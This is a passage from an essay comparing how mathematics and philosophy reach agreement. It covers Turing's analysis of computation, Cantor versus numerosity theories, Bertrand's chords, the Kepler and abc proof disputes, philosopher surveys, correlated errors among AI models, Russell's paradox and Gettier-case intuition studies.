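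- Each state is a mathematical structure, and replacing it with an exact copy built from different objects makes no difference.
- A fixed, finite description governs every step.
- The calculation starts with only operations that are undeniably computable.

From precise versions of these, they prove that anyone who calculates in this way can compute only the functions that Turing machines can. Robin Gandy and Wilfried Sieg had earlier proposed axioms that depended on a particular way of representing states. In *Unconstrained Church-Turing thesis cannot possibly be true*, Gurevich (2019) explains that he set out to describe all classical algorithms, including those that work with real numbers, and not to prove the thesis. Describing all of them may have been easier than describing only the ones a person could carry out.

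In 2013 the philosopher Saul Kripke suggested another argument, based on the claim that a calculation is a deduction from its instructions. If first-order logic can express every mathematical deduction, then a Turing machine can do any calculation, because it can find every proof in that logic.

These arguments narrow the appeal to intuition but don't remove it. A sceptic has to reject one of the four postulates, or Kripke's claim about first-order logic, and can't just say that calculation is a vague idea. Gödel later objected to one of Turing's assumptions. He thought that the mind keeps developing, so the number of its distinguishable states might grow without limit. This objection is about minds and doesn't seem to threaten the claim about following fixed rules. A computer could check the derivation from the postulates, just as computers have checked versions of Gödel's argument for God's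 existence, but people would still have to decide whether to accept the postulates.

### Cantor and the size of infinite sets

Turing's definition of computation has had hardly any serious rivals. The mathematical definition of "how many" has had more, because our intuitions about size conflict when sets are infinite.

Galileo gave the best-known example in 1638. The squares 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are only some of the whole numbers, so there seem to be fewer of them. But you can pair every whole number with its square, 1 with 1, 2 with 4, 3 with 9 and so on, with nothing left over on either side, so there seem to be equally many. The two tests always agree for finite sets, but for infinite sets you can't keep both the principle that paired sets have the same size and the principle that a whole is larger than its part. Galileo concluded that "equal", "greater" and "less" don't apply to infinite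 quantities.

The ninth-century mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra held that the even numbers are half of all numbers and the multiples of three are a third, since one in every three consecutive numbers is a multiple of three (Mancosu 2009, *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers*).

In the late nineteenth century Georg Cantor chose pairing and gave up the part–whole principle. This gave mathematicians a large new theory, which they had to repair after Russell's paradox. Cantor showed that there are more infinite decimals than whole numbers. Given any list of infinite decimals, you can write a new one that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, using only 4s and 5s. The new decimal isn't on the list, so no list can be complete. Turing's machine that copies the nth digit of the nth sequence comes from this argument.

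Theories of *numerosity* keep the part–whole principle instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* explains that you count how many members of a set are among the first n whole numbers, for every n. This gives 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and so on for the odd numbers, and 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and so on for the odd primes. The count for the odd primes is always lower, so their numerosity is smaller, whereas Cantor's theory gives both sets the same size.

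Comparing sizes is harder when neither set is always ahead. For the even numbers the counts are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, which equal those for the odd numbers at every even n but are one lower at every odd n. The theory handles this with an *ultrafilter*, which specifies which collections of positions count as "large". Either the even positions are large or the odd ones are, but not both. There are as many odd numbers as even numbers if the even positions are large, and one more odd number if the odd positions are. Nothing in our ordinary idea of size seems to favour either choice. *Bolzano and the Part-Whole Principle* (Trlifajová, 2019) develops an alternative in which each countable set has a unique size, but two sizes can't always be ranked.

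Gödel thought Cantor's choice to define equal size by pairing was inevitable. He argued in 1947 that the number of things in a collection shouldn't change when you change only their properties or arrangement. If you could turn the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on into 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, you wouldn't have added or removed anything. This is a strong argument for pairing, but someone who starts from the principle that a whole is larger than any of its parts can reject it. Mancosu disputes that Cantor's choice was inevitable, and the existence of a consistent alternative supports him. Cantor's theory has been far more useful so far, partly because pairing works for sets whose members have no natural order. That is a good reason to use his definition, but it doesn't show that "how many" always meant this.

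### Bertrand's chords

Probability became precise in a different way, through axioms that Andrey Kolmogorov gave in 1933. No probability is negative, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes add up to 1, and if no two events in a group can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. So the probability of rolling a 5 or a 6 with a fair die is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. With a version of the addition rule for infinite sequences of events, mathematicians could prove almost everything they wanted about probability.

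Kolmogorov's axioms don't define probability, though. Shares of a field's area also obey them, since no share is negative, the whole field's share is 1, and you can add the shares of plots that don't overlap. A 70 per cent chance of rain might mean that it rains on 70 per cent of similar days, that the forecaster is fairly confident, or that the atmosphere has a certain physical tendency to produce rain. Philosophers still disagree about what it means, but people on every side use the axioms, which may be why the axioms were so easy to accept.

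A problem that Joseph Bertrand published in 1889 shows what the axioms leave open. He asked for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

You could pick the chord's two ends at random on the circle. If you turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end, the chord is longer than a side when its other end lands on the arc between the other two corners. The three corners divide the circle into equal arcs, so the probability is 1/3.

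You could instead pick a radius, choose a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. A side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than the side if the point is in the inner half of the radius, which has probability 1/2.

Or you could choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. The chord is longer if its midpoint is inside a concentric circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

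All three calculations are correct, and a proof assistant would accept them all. Kolmogorov's axioms require you to specify how you choose the chord before you calculate, and "at random" doesn't do that. In 1973 the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued for 1/2, partly because if you throw straws at a circle from a distance, the answer shouldn't depend on the circle's exact position. His argument is convincing for straws, but if you choose the chord's two ends by spinning a pointer twice, the answer is 1/3.

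### What stays philosophical

In each of these cases, someone made a conceptual choice, mathematicians then proved many results that anyone could check, and part of the original question stayed philosophical. People still argue about whether minds do more than follow rules, which notion of size is the right one, and what a probability is. Most of the labour went into the proofs, and AI systems are now extremely good at writing proofs. The conceptual choice can take only a few pages, as Turing's account of a person calculating did.

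Evidential and causal decision theory have already given Newcomb's problem some of this treatment. But so far neither theory has settled the matter for someone who had rejected an earlier proposal, as Turing's analysis did for Gödel.

Russell writes in *The Value of Philosophy*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*, that people stop calling a subject philosophy as soon as definite knowledge about it becomes possible. Astronomy used to be part of philosophy, and so was psychology until shortly before he wrote. The questions that nobody can yet answer remain as a "residue". This is a reason to be careful about concluding that philosophical questions will keep turning into mathematics or science, and that AI will speed this up.

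If so, today's philosophical questions aren't a fair sample of all the questions philosophers have asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there were once 100 questions, of which 40 were tractable, with a 50 per cent chance each century of turning into a science, and 60 were stubborn, with a 5 per cent chance. In the first century you would expect 20 tractable questions and 3 stubborn ones to leave philosophy, or 23 per cent of the total. Only 20 of the remaining 77 would be tractable, so the expected number leaving in the next century would be about 13, or 17 per cent. Someone who extrapolated from the first century would be too optimistic, and the error would grow if they used only famous successes like Turing's.

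But the same selection can make people too pessimistic. Philosophy's successes now count as logic, computer science or physics, so anyone who looks only at what philosophers still argue about will find few of them. In 1930, "what can be calculated by rule?" might have looked as vague as many philosophical questions do today. Philosophers have also had little time to work on some questions, such as Newcomb's problem, which dates only from around 1960.

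Russell adds that selection is "only a part of the truth". He thought that people would never answer some questions, such as whether the universe has a purpose, unless the human mind gained powers "of quite a different order". AI systems may already have such powers for proofs, but it's hard to see how proofs would help with the purpose of the universe. AI systems could help more with questions where the slow part is working out what a proposed definition implies. A philosopher who proposes a new theory of rational choice may wait years for colleagues to find the cases it handles badly. If an AI system could find them in an afternoon, philosophers could discard bad theories much faster, although someone would still have to think of a good one and persuade the others.

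## The Kepler and abc proofs: how mathematicians reach agreement

Mathematicians, like philosophers, sometimes have trouble persuading one another, even with a proof. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Sam Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how tightly equal balls can be packed, and it took sixteen years to remove the last doubts. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof of the abc conjecture, about whole numbers, and most experts still don't accept it. These cases show what mathematicians rely on to reach agreement, much of which philosophers lack.

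### Kepler's oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of space. The claim attracted bad proofs. Around 1990 Wu-Yi Hsiang of Berkeley said he had a proof, and Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, recalls answering him with explicit counterexamples to his work. The field was "toxic" for a few years until Hales won the debate.

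Hales and Ferguson replaced a question about infinitely many balls with one about a single ball and its neighbours. In a later version of the proof, each ball has radius 1, so the centres of two touching balls are 2 apart. A neighbour that touches the central ball scores 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 when the centres are 2.52 apart, so a neighbour at 2.26 scores a half. In the orange stack, each ball touches twelve others and the next nearest are too far away to score, so the total is 12. The main task is to prove that no arrangement scores more than 12. If one did, its pattern of neighbours would match one of a finite list of networks. A computer produced the list and then ruled out the networks one at a time.

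The full proof of the Kepler conjecture has about 300 pages of text and three computer programs. Twelve referees worked on it for years, then gave up from exhaustion. Every detail they checked was essentially correct, but there was far too much to check reliably. According to an account of the review quoted in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015), the referees had "a strong degree of conviction" that the approach was right. The journal published the full proof in 2006 without complete certification.

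By then Hales had started a project to check the whole proof with HOL Light and Isabelle, two proof assistants older than Lean. The project finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years and half a million lines of code. The team corrected hundreds of small errors, and the most serious one they found was also repairable. So the referees' conviction and their reluctance to certify the proof were both justified.

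The project checked a version of the 1998 proof that Hales had rewritten to make it easier to formalise, using Christian Marchal's new way of dividing up space. Hales and his colleagues say that they can't vouch for the original, but they did settle whether Kepler was right, which is what people mostly wanted to know.

### A gap that one side can't see

The abc conjecture concerns sums a + b = c of positive whole numbers that share no prime factor. You multiply the primes that divide a, b or c, using each prime once, and compare the product with c. For 4 + 9 = 13, the primes are 2, 3 and 13, and their product is 78, which is much larger than 13. For 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is only 30. Sums in which c is larger than the product are rare. The conjecture is that if you raise the product to any fixed power above 1, such as 1.01, only finitely many sums have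 a c larger than the result.

Mochizuki's proof used his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which had a large vocabulary that other number theorists had never seen. Three months after he released it, O'Neil (2012), in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved*, argued that someone who has convinced only himself hasn't proved anything, and that it was Mochizuki's job to convince others. According to *easy as abc* (2022), the proof still wasn't accepted after workshops in 2015 and 2016.

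In March 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix, two experts in number theory, spent a week in Kyoto discussing Mochizuki's claimed proof with him and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. Scholze and Stix came away convinced that there was no proof. In *Why abc is still a conjecture*, they trace the problem to a single step, Corollary 3.12 of Mochizuki's third paper.

That step compares quantities that live on separate copies of the number line, so you have to specify how to convert between the copies. One of the conversions needs a factor of j², where j is 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scholze and Stix drew a diagram of all the copies and found that following the conversions all the way round multiplies the quantity you started with by j². It is like changing £100 into euros, then dollars, then back into pounds, and ending up with £400. You can choose consistent conversions, but then the factor of j² disappears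 and the inequality that was supposed to imply the conjecture is almost empty.

On the last day, Mochizuki replied that the conversions do agree, up to some "blurring". Scholze and Stix thought the blurring would have to be so large that it would again make the inequality useless. Mochizuki has since maintained that they wrongly merged copies that his theory keeps apart. The blog post *ABC is Still a Conjecture* quotes him as saying that the only justification he could find for merging them was "I don't see why not".

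In 2020 a journal run by Mochizuki's institute, with Mochizuki as chief editor, accepted the proof, but this didn't settle the dispute. *Latest on abc* calls it unheard of for a major journal to publish an important proof while experts stand by a public claim that it is flawed. Joshi (2025) argued in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* that Mochizuki's proof was incomplete, that Scholze and Stix were also wrong, and that his own work filled the gap. Mochizuki and Scholze both reject his argument.

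### Where abc stands in late 2026

Two groups are now trying to put Mochizuki's theory into Lean. The first, Project LANA, has leaders with ties to both Mochizuki and Scholze. ZEN University's *ZEN Mathematics Center Announces New Project LANA for Computer-Assisted Verification* (2026) lists among them Hoshi, who was on Mochizuki's side in the 2018 talks, and Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz, who had led a Lean check of a difficult theorem at Scholze's request. In July the project suspended judgement. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) reports that many members still can't see how Corollary 3.12 follows from the theorem before it, and that they don't know whether the gap is in the proof or in their own understanding. They had read Scholze and Stix's report, so they didn't identify the difficult step independently, but they had spent more than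 a year on the theory and had good reason to get past that step if they could.

Mochizuki leads the other effort, which he divides into five stages in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026). He says his group is early in the first stage, which covers the disputed step. He considers the logic of that step simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it to people who he thinks keep misunderstanding him. He describes the code so far as "skeletal" and not yet fit for general release.

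Then on 7 December, after his work on the Riemann hypothesis, Levent Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous conjectures with heavy use of Claude. Raw Story's *The world will never be the same* (2026) reports that he had released only the formal statements, with Lean's placeholder "sorry" where each proof should be, and said the proofs would be out soon. He also wrote that they had searched for and found "the right definition". If Claude found it, that would be stronger evidence of wider ability than another proof of a given statement, but the announcement doesn't make clear who did.

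A Lean proof would settle the abc conjecture, but not whether Mochizuki had proved it in 2012. Timothy Chow, commenting under Woit's blog post *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)*, explains that a proof assistant can refute a false theorem but not someone's claim to have a proof of a true one. If nobody manages to formalise Mochizuki's argument, he can always blame the people who tried. Hales's project had the same limitation, but it didn't matter because Hales was happy to replace his proof with a better one.

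### Why most errors don't become disputes

The abc affair is famous because it is so unusual. Normally, mathematicians come to agree that a proof has an error, then repair it or withdraw the claim. Bailey (2026), in *AI software completes a formal proof of Fermat’s Last Theorem*, recalls that Andrew Wiles submitted a proof of the theorem in 1993, others found an error, and Wiles repaired it with his former student Richard Taylor. Marchal at first seemed to claim a new proof of the Kepler conjecture in 2007, but backed away when people found that his calculations were incomplete. A mathematician who comments on Woit's blog as "DL" had pointed out eight to ten such errors in ten years. Those who had made the errors typically thought for a couple of days that DL had misunderstood, then agreed that there was a gap, and withdrew the claim if they couldn't fix it within a few months.

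To agree on whether a proof is correct, both sides need the same standard of proof, and the critic has to be able to point to where the proof falls short. Even the abc dispute meets these conditions better than most philosophical disputes. Everyone involved accepts that the argument fails if the conversions are inconsistent. They have narrowed years of disagreement to one corollary, and neither side suggests that the disagreement is a matter of taste.

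Mathematicians also reuse one another's results. The inequality about neighbouring balls has been enough to settle two other open conjectures in geometry, and people who build on a result have a reason to read it closely. But reuse can spread mistakes, because nobody has time to check everything they cite. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians tend to rely on people they know and journals they trust. In the abc case, this led to conflicting conclusions, because a respected journal accepted the proof and respected experts rejected it.

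Formal checking was a last resort for Hales because it took 20 work-years. It now takes much less time, as Claude's 11 days on Fermat's Last Theorem showed. Faster formalisation will probably prevent many disputes like the one over Kepler. It helps less with a proof like Mochizuki's, because you have to know what the argument is before you can write it in Lean.

### What philosophers believe

Philosophers often point out one another's mistakes but rarely end up agreeing on the main question. The best evidence on this is the 2020 PhilPapers survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly from departments in English-speaking countries, along with others who publish in English, and 1,785 (about 23 per cent) took part. The survey had 100 questions, and respondents could accept or lean towards an answer, choose several, or give replies such as "the question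 is too unclear to answer".

| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Is there an external world? | Yes, and we can know about it 80%; idealism 7%; scepticism 5% |
| Is there a God? | Atheism 67%; theism 19% |
| Are there objective moral facts? | Moral realism 62%; anti-realism 26% |
| Do we have free will? | Yes, even if determinism is true 59%; yes, and determinism is false 19%; no 11% |
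| Do abstract objects such as numbers exist? | No 42%; yes 38% |

These figures have obvious weaknesses. More than three-quarters of those invited didn't answer, and philosophers who dislike labels may have been especially unlikely to respond. A survey of live debates will also find more disagreement than a survey of everything philosophers believe. But mathematicians and computer scientists often agree even about unsolved problems. In a 2019 poll by the computer scientist William Gasarch, 88 per cent of respondents thought that P and NP are different, which means roughly that some problems have answers that are much harder to find than to check. Philosophers have had far longer to think about free will and are much further from agreement.

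Chalmers used the 2009 version of the survey in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2015). He argues that if a field has converged on the truth about its big questions, its members must largely agree on the answers. Philosophers don't, so philosophy hasn't converged on the truth in the way that mathematics and the hard sciences have. This could be true even if some philosophers know the answers and the field has made other kinds of progress, such as finding better arguments and seeing more clearly what each view commits you to.

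His explanation is that in mathematics, people usually have to accept an argument's conclusion even if it surprises them, whereas in philosophy, people who dislike a conclusion can usually reject a premise without giving up much. One example is an argument that determinism rules out free will. If determinism is true, your actions follow from the laws of nature and the state of the world before you were born. You control neither, so you don't control your actions. Philosophers who believe in both free will and determinism know this argument well. Most of them reply that you can control an action in the sense that matters, by acting on your own reasons, even if it follows from things you don't control. Both sides have learned a lot from the argument about what they disagree on, but they are not much closer to agreeing.

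Daniel Stoljar replies in *Philosophical Progress* (2017) that philosophers have solved many big questions, but we overlook this because new questions take over the old ones' names. For example, Descartes argued in 1637 that no machine could ever use words to respond sensibly to whatever people said to it, and took this as a sign that people have a nonphysical soul. Nobody can defend that argument now. People still speak of "the mind–body problem", but they now usually mean the question of why physical processes should come with any experience at all. Stoljar seems right about many cases, and his account makes the history of philosophy look better than the survey does. But it doesn't explain why people who have read the same arguments still disagree so persistently about the current questions.

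By contrast, Bryan Frances argues in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress* (2017) that philosophers agree about a great deal, including which considerations count for or against a view and what would follow if certain assumptions were true. The survey mostly didn't cover these kinds of agreement. Chalmers could accept nearly all of this, since his claim was about answers to the big questions. But Frances's point matters for comparing the two fields, because much of the agreement among mathematicians is also about what follows from given assumptions.

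### Agreement about axioms

Mathematicians nearly always agree on whether a theorem follows from given axioms. They agree less about which axioms are true, although most rarely have to think about it.

The continuum hypothesis is the best-known example. Cantor showed that there are more infinite decimals than whole numbers, and he conjectured that no set has a size in between. Kurt Gödel proved in the 1930s that the standard axioms of set theory can't refute this, and Paul Cohen proved in 1963 that they can't prove it either (assuming the axioms are consistent). Settling the question would require a new axiom, and set theorists disagree about which one to add. Hugh Woodin argued for years that the hypothesis is probably false, then developed a theory on which it would be true. Joel David Hamkins thinks that there are many equally real universes of sets, that the hypothesis holds in some and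 fails in others, and that there is nothing more to find out. This looks very much like a dispute in philosophy, where some experts also change sides and others reject the question.

Constructive mathematicians disagree with their colleagues about logic. Suppose you want to show that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Let x be √2 raised to the power √2. If x is rational, you are done. If x is irrational, raising it to the power √2 gives 2, which is rational, so you are also done. Most mathematicians accept this proof. A constructivist objects that it doesn't show which case gives the real example, and that you can't assume x is either rational or irrational until you can show which. Both sides agree that the proof works if you accept that assumption. One of Lean's standard axioms is a form of the axiom of choice, which implies the assumption, so constructivists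 would reject some proofs that Lean accepts.

In *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), the philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane uses such cases to argue that agreement doesn't set mathematics apart from ethics. He thinks disputes about moral principles should be compared with disputes about axioms, not with disputes about whether a proof is valid. People can also agree on what follows from a moral principle.

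Mathematicians disagree about some axioms, but these disputes cause much less trouble than disputes over moral principles. Gödel's work implies that if you can prove a statement purely about whole numbers using the continuum hypothesis, you can also prove it without. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to such a statement, so Woodin and Hamkins's dispute doesn't affect whether it can be proved. In philosophy, the answer to the original question often depends on the disputed premises, such as what it takes to control an action.

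Clarke-Doane gives another reason for the difference. If two systems of axioms are both consistent, you can study both and say that each is true of its own subject matter. You could say the same about two systems of ethics, but you would still have to decide what to do. Suppose people deserve punishment only for what they could have avoided, and determinism means that nobody could have avoided anything. Nearly all philosophers could agree that it follows from these premises that nobody deserves punishment if determinism is true, but a judge who agreed would still have to decide on a sentence.

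Mathematicians can publish a conditional claim as a finished result when nearly everyone accepts the axioms. Philosophers often still dispute the premises of such a claim, which limits how much AI's skill at conditional reasoning can help them agree.

### Would agreement among AI systems help?

If philosophers can't agree, perhaps we could ask many AI systems and see whether they agree. Language models have read far more philosophy than any person, and they have no reputation to protect. If five models from different companies all concluded that free will is compatible with determinism, would that be good evidence that it is?

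How much agreement among AI models should raise your confidence depends on how independent the models are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each model has a 0.7 chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and that you start out thinking the two answers equally likely. If the models make their mistakes independently, five matching answers should raise your probability to about 0.99. If they are effectively copies of one another, the last four answers add no evidence, and your probability should be only 0.7. Now suppose that 80 per cent of the time they all repeat a single shared judgement, and the rest of the time they judge independently. Five matching answers then raise your probability to only 0.71, barely more than one answer would. A small amount of independence adds little evidence because, when the models all agree, the most likely reason is the shared judgement.

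Real models seem to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On questions with four options, chance alone would produce about 33 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. The researchers could tell shared knowledge from shared error because these questions had known answers, but we can't do that with free will.

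The uniformity extends to questions without a right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to many models and found strikingly similar replies. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers* (2026) finds that when language models stand in for professional philosophers, their answers vary less than those of the real philosophers. A model that imitates philosophers badly might still reason well, but the finding is a reason for caution about using simulated philosophers to find out where the profession is heading.

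AI models could easily agree on a philosophical view for reasons unrelated to whether it is true. Developers train them on largely the same books and websites, so if most of what people have written about free will favours one view, every model will have absorbed that preference. Developers also train models on text that other models wrote, and reward them for answers that human raters like, which may favour moderate and familiar opinions. Philosophers have shared influences too, since they read the same classics and study in a few leading departments, but they can build a reputation by disagreeing with their teachers.

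Agreement among the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof was more useful because people had written them separately, so they were unlikely to share a fault. To get something similar in philosophy, a developer could train several models on different collections of text, some containing no philosophy, and reward them in different ways. If models that started with different views moved towards the same one after working through the arguments, that would be much stronger evidence than five chatbots giving the same answer. It would still be weaker than agreement among proof checkers, because someone would have to choose what all the models learned about reasoning.

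## Russell's paradox and Gettier's cases: what intuitions are for

If you keep asking people why they accept a premise, you usually reach an *intuition*, a judgement that seems true to them even though they haven't inferred it from an argument. Two episodes suggest that mathematicians and philosophers use intuitions differently. In 1901 Bertrand Russell found that an obvious-looking principle about sets leads to a contradiction, and mathematicians gave up the principle. In 1963 Edmund Gettier described people whose beliefs fit a standard definition of knowledge but don't seem to be knowledge. Philosophers kept the intuition that these people lack knowledge and gave up the definition.

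### The set of all sets that aren't members of themselves

A set is a collection of things, called its members, that we treat as a single object. It seems obvious that every condition defines a set. For example, "is a prime number" defines the set of primes, and "is a town in Wales" defines the set of Welsh towns. Mathematicians now call a theory that assumes this *naive set theory*.

Most sets are not members of themselves, since the set of Welsh towns isn't a town. But the set of everything that isn't a Welsh town isn't a Welsh town either, so it would be a member of itself. Russell considered the condition "is not a member of itself". If every condition defines a set, there is a set R such that, for every x,

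x ∈ R if and only if x ∉ x

where ∈ means "is a member of" and ∉ means "is not a member of". Since this holds for everything, it holds for R:

R ∈ R if and only if R ∉ R

So if R is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is.

Russell wrote to the logician Gottlob Frege about this in June 1902. Frege had spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and the second volume of that work was already with the printer. One of those laws led to the contradiction. Frege added an appendix in which he admitted the problem and said that this law had never seemed as evident to him as the others.

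In 1908 Ernst Zermelo published axioms under which a condition can only pick out members of a set you already have. Given any set A, you can form the set B of all members of A that aren't members of themselves. If B were a member of A, you could repeat Russell's argument and get a contradiction. So B isn't a member of A, which is not contradictory. Since A could be any set, Russell's argument now proves the theorem that there is no set of all sets. Zermelo's other axioms supply the sets to start from, including an infinite one.

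Automatic provers can find Russell's contradiction at once, so an AI system needs no intuitions about sets to discover that naive set theory fails. Choosing a replacement is harder. Russell preferred to sort objects into levels and allow a set to contain only things from lower levels. Most mathematicians use a descendant of Zermelo's axioms, while Lean uses a distant descendant of Russell's levels.

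### Smith, Jones and the ten coins

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier attacked the definition of knowledge as a true belief that you are justified in holding.

In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith himself will get the job, and by chance he also has ten coins in his pocket, although he doesn't know this. So Smith's belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but it seems clear that it isn't knowledge.

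Most philosophers agreed, and Timothy Williamson writes that they accepted the refutation "almost overnight" (quoted in Kim and Yuan, *No Cross-Cultural Differences in Gettier Car Case Intuition*). They then tried to repair the definition, much as mathematicians had repaired Euler's formula. One proposal was that you don't know something if you inferred it from a false claim, as Smith inferred his belief from the claim that Jones would get the job. But suppose Henry drives through an area full of fake barns, which are only painted fronts, and happens to look at the one real barn. He believes it is a barn without inferring this from anything false. Many philosophers think he still doesn't know, though others disagree. *Gettier Across Cultures* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2015) counts dozens of such proposals, none of which has won wide acceptance.

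In 1994 Linda Zagzebski gave a general reason to expect this. Suppose a new definition adds some condition that doesn't guarantee truth. Then someone could meet the condition but, through bad luck, have a false belief. If we change the story so that good luck makes the belief true after all, the person meets the new definition but is right only by luck, like Smith. This is close to a proof that no definition of this form can work. But the argument depends on the premise that someone who is right only by luck doesn't know, and the support for that premise is largely the intuition Gettier relied on.

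### Can a proof overrule an intuition?

Russell's paradox and Gettier's cases suggest that mathematicians use intuitions as a guide that a proof can overrule, while philosophers often have no better evidence that could overrule theirs.

Russell and Gettier each showed that a set of claims can't all be true. In Gettier's case, the claims are that knowledge is justified true belief, that Smith has a justified true belief, and that Smith doesn't know. Lean could easily confirm that these are inconsistent. But Russell got his contradiction from the principle about sets alone, so anyone who accepts ordinary logic has to give up that principle, whereas with Gettier's case you can choose which claim to reject.

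Some people have rejected the others. In 2003 the philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that we might do better to keep the definition and treat the verdict about Smith as a mistake, because the definition is simple and systematic. You could also deny that Smith was justified. *Supplement to Lectures on Gettier's "Is JTB Knowledge?"*, a set of university lecture notes, points out that on an older conception, knowledge had to follow deductively from self-evident premises. Nobody could then be justified in believing something false, but Gettier's argument requires Smith to have a justified false belief about Jones.

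Mathematicians can't avoid intuition entirely either. A proof can overrule an intuition only if people accept its axioms. Kurt Gödel thought we accept the axioms of set theory because they "force themselves upon us as being true", which he compared to perception. But he also thought people could come to accept an axiom because of its consequences, if it settled many questions and shortened many proofs. Russell had made a similar point in 1907. He argued that we are more certain that 2 + 2 = 4 than of any axiom from which we might derive it, so the derivation is often better evidence for the axiom than for the sum.

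The axiom of choice shows how mathematicians weigh one intuition against another. According to the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets that don't overlap, there is a set containing exactly one member from each. This sounds plausible even for infinite collections. But in 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that you can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Most mathematicians kept the axiom and gave up the idea that every piece of a ball has a volume. No proof forced this choice, and they could have kept that idea and rejected the axiom instead.

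Philosophers call this sort of weighing *reflective equilibrium*. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith 2026) describes it as going back and forth between general principles and intuitions about cases until they fit together as well as possible. Intuitions count for something, but you can discard one to keep a simple and appealing principle. Suppose a surgeon could secretly kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. The principle that we should do whatever produces the most well-being seems to imply that the surgeon should do it. Most people reject the principle for this reason. But some utilitarians instead reject the intuition that the killing is wrong, because we formed it in a world where such surgeons would get caught and people would stop trusting hospitals.

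Philosophers can overrule intuitions, and mathematicians rely on some, so the two fields differ only in how much they depend on intuitions, but the difference is large. Mathematicians need only a few intuitions, about their axioms, while philosophers often need a new one for each new case.

### Do philosophers use intuitions at all?

Some philosophers think the contrast is a mistake. In *Philosophy without Intuitions* (2012), Herman Cappelen examined well-known thought experiments and argued that the philosophers who proposed them give reasons for their verdicts and don't treat intuitions as evidence. In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, for example, Gettier explains that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, while Smith based it on a count of the coins in Jones's. Cappelen is right that this is a reason, but it supports the verdict that Smith lacks knowledge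 only if you already think that people can't know something when their evidence has so little to do with what makes it true, and Gettier doesn't argue for that.

Williamson accepts that philosophers rely on verdicts about cases like Gettier's but denies that these verdicts are a special kind of evidence. In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), he argues that we judge imagined cases with the same abilities we use to judge real ones. You don't need a special faculty to tell that someone looking at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time doesn't know what time it is. Williamson also holds that our evidence is the fact that Gettier's character Smith doesn't know, not the psychological fact that this seems true to us.

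If Williamson is right, a language model that uses "know" correctly in ordinary conversation already has much of what it needs to judge Gettier's cases. But if the ability is so ordinary, most people should also agree with philosophers about these cases, and researchers have checked whether they do.

### Bob and the Buick

Jonathan Weinberg, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich ran the first well-known test, published as *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions* (2001). They gave students at Rutgers University a story about Bob, who thinks his friend Jill drives an American car because she has driven a Buick for many years. But a thief has stolen the Buick, and Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

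About three-quarters of the Western students gave the standard answer, that Bob only believes it. Most of the students of East Asian or South Asian descent said that he really knows. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had expected a difference, because earlier work suggested that East Asians classify things more by similarity, and Bob's situation closely resembles ordinary knowledge. Answers also varied with education. In another story, someone believes that nicotine pills don't cause cancer, and tobacco companies might have faked the evidence but hadn't. Among adults who had been to college, 83 per cent said that the person "only believes" this, compared with 50 per cent of those who hadn't.

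If these results were right, philosophers who relied on their own intuitions might just be describing how educated Westerners use the word "know". But researchers who repeated the Buick experiment got different results. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues found no sign of the cultural difference at a Canadian university, nor did Hamid Seyedsayamdost, who worked mostly in Britain. Kim and Yuan then gave the original story, word for word, to students at Yale.

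| Study | Group | People | Said that Bob only believes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rutgers, 2001 | Western | 66 | 74% |
| Rutgers, 2001 | East Asian | 23 | 43% |
| Rutgers, 2001 | Indian subcontinent | 23 | 39% |
| Yale, 2015 | Caucasian | 58 | 86% |
| Yale, 2015 | East Asian | 82 | 85% |

Kim and Yuan also checked whether their East Asian students had simply absorbed Western culture. Native English speakers gave the standard answer 87 per cent of the time, and the others 84 per cent.

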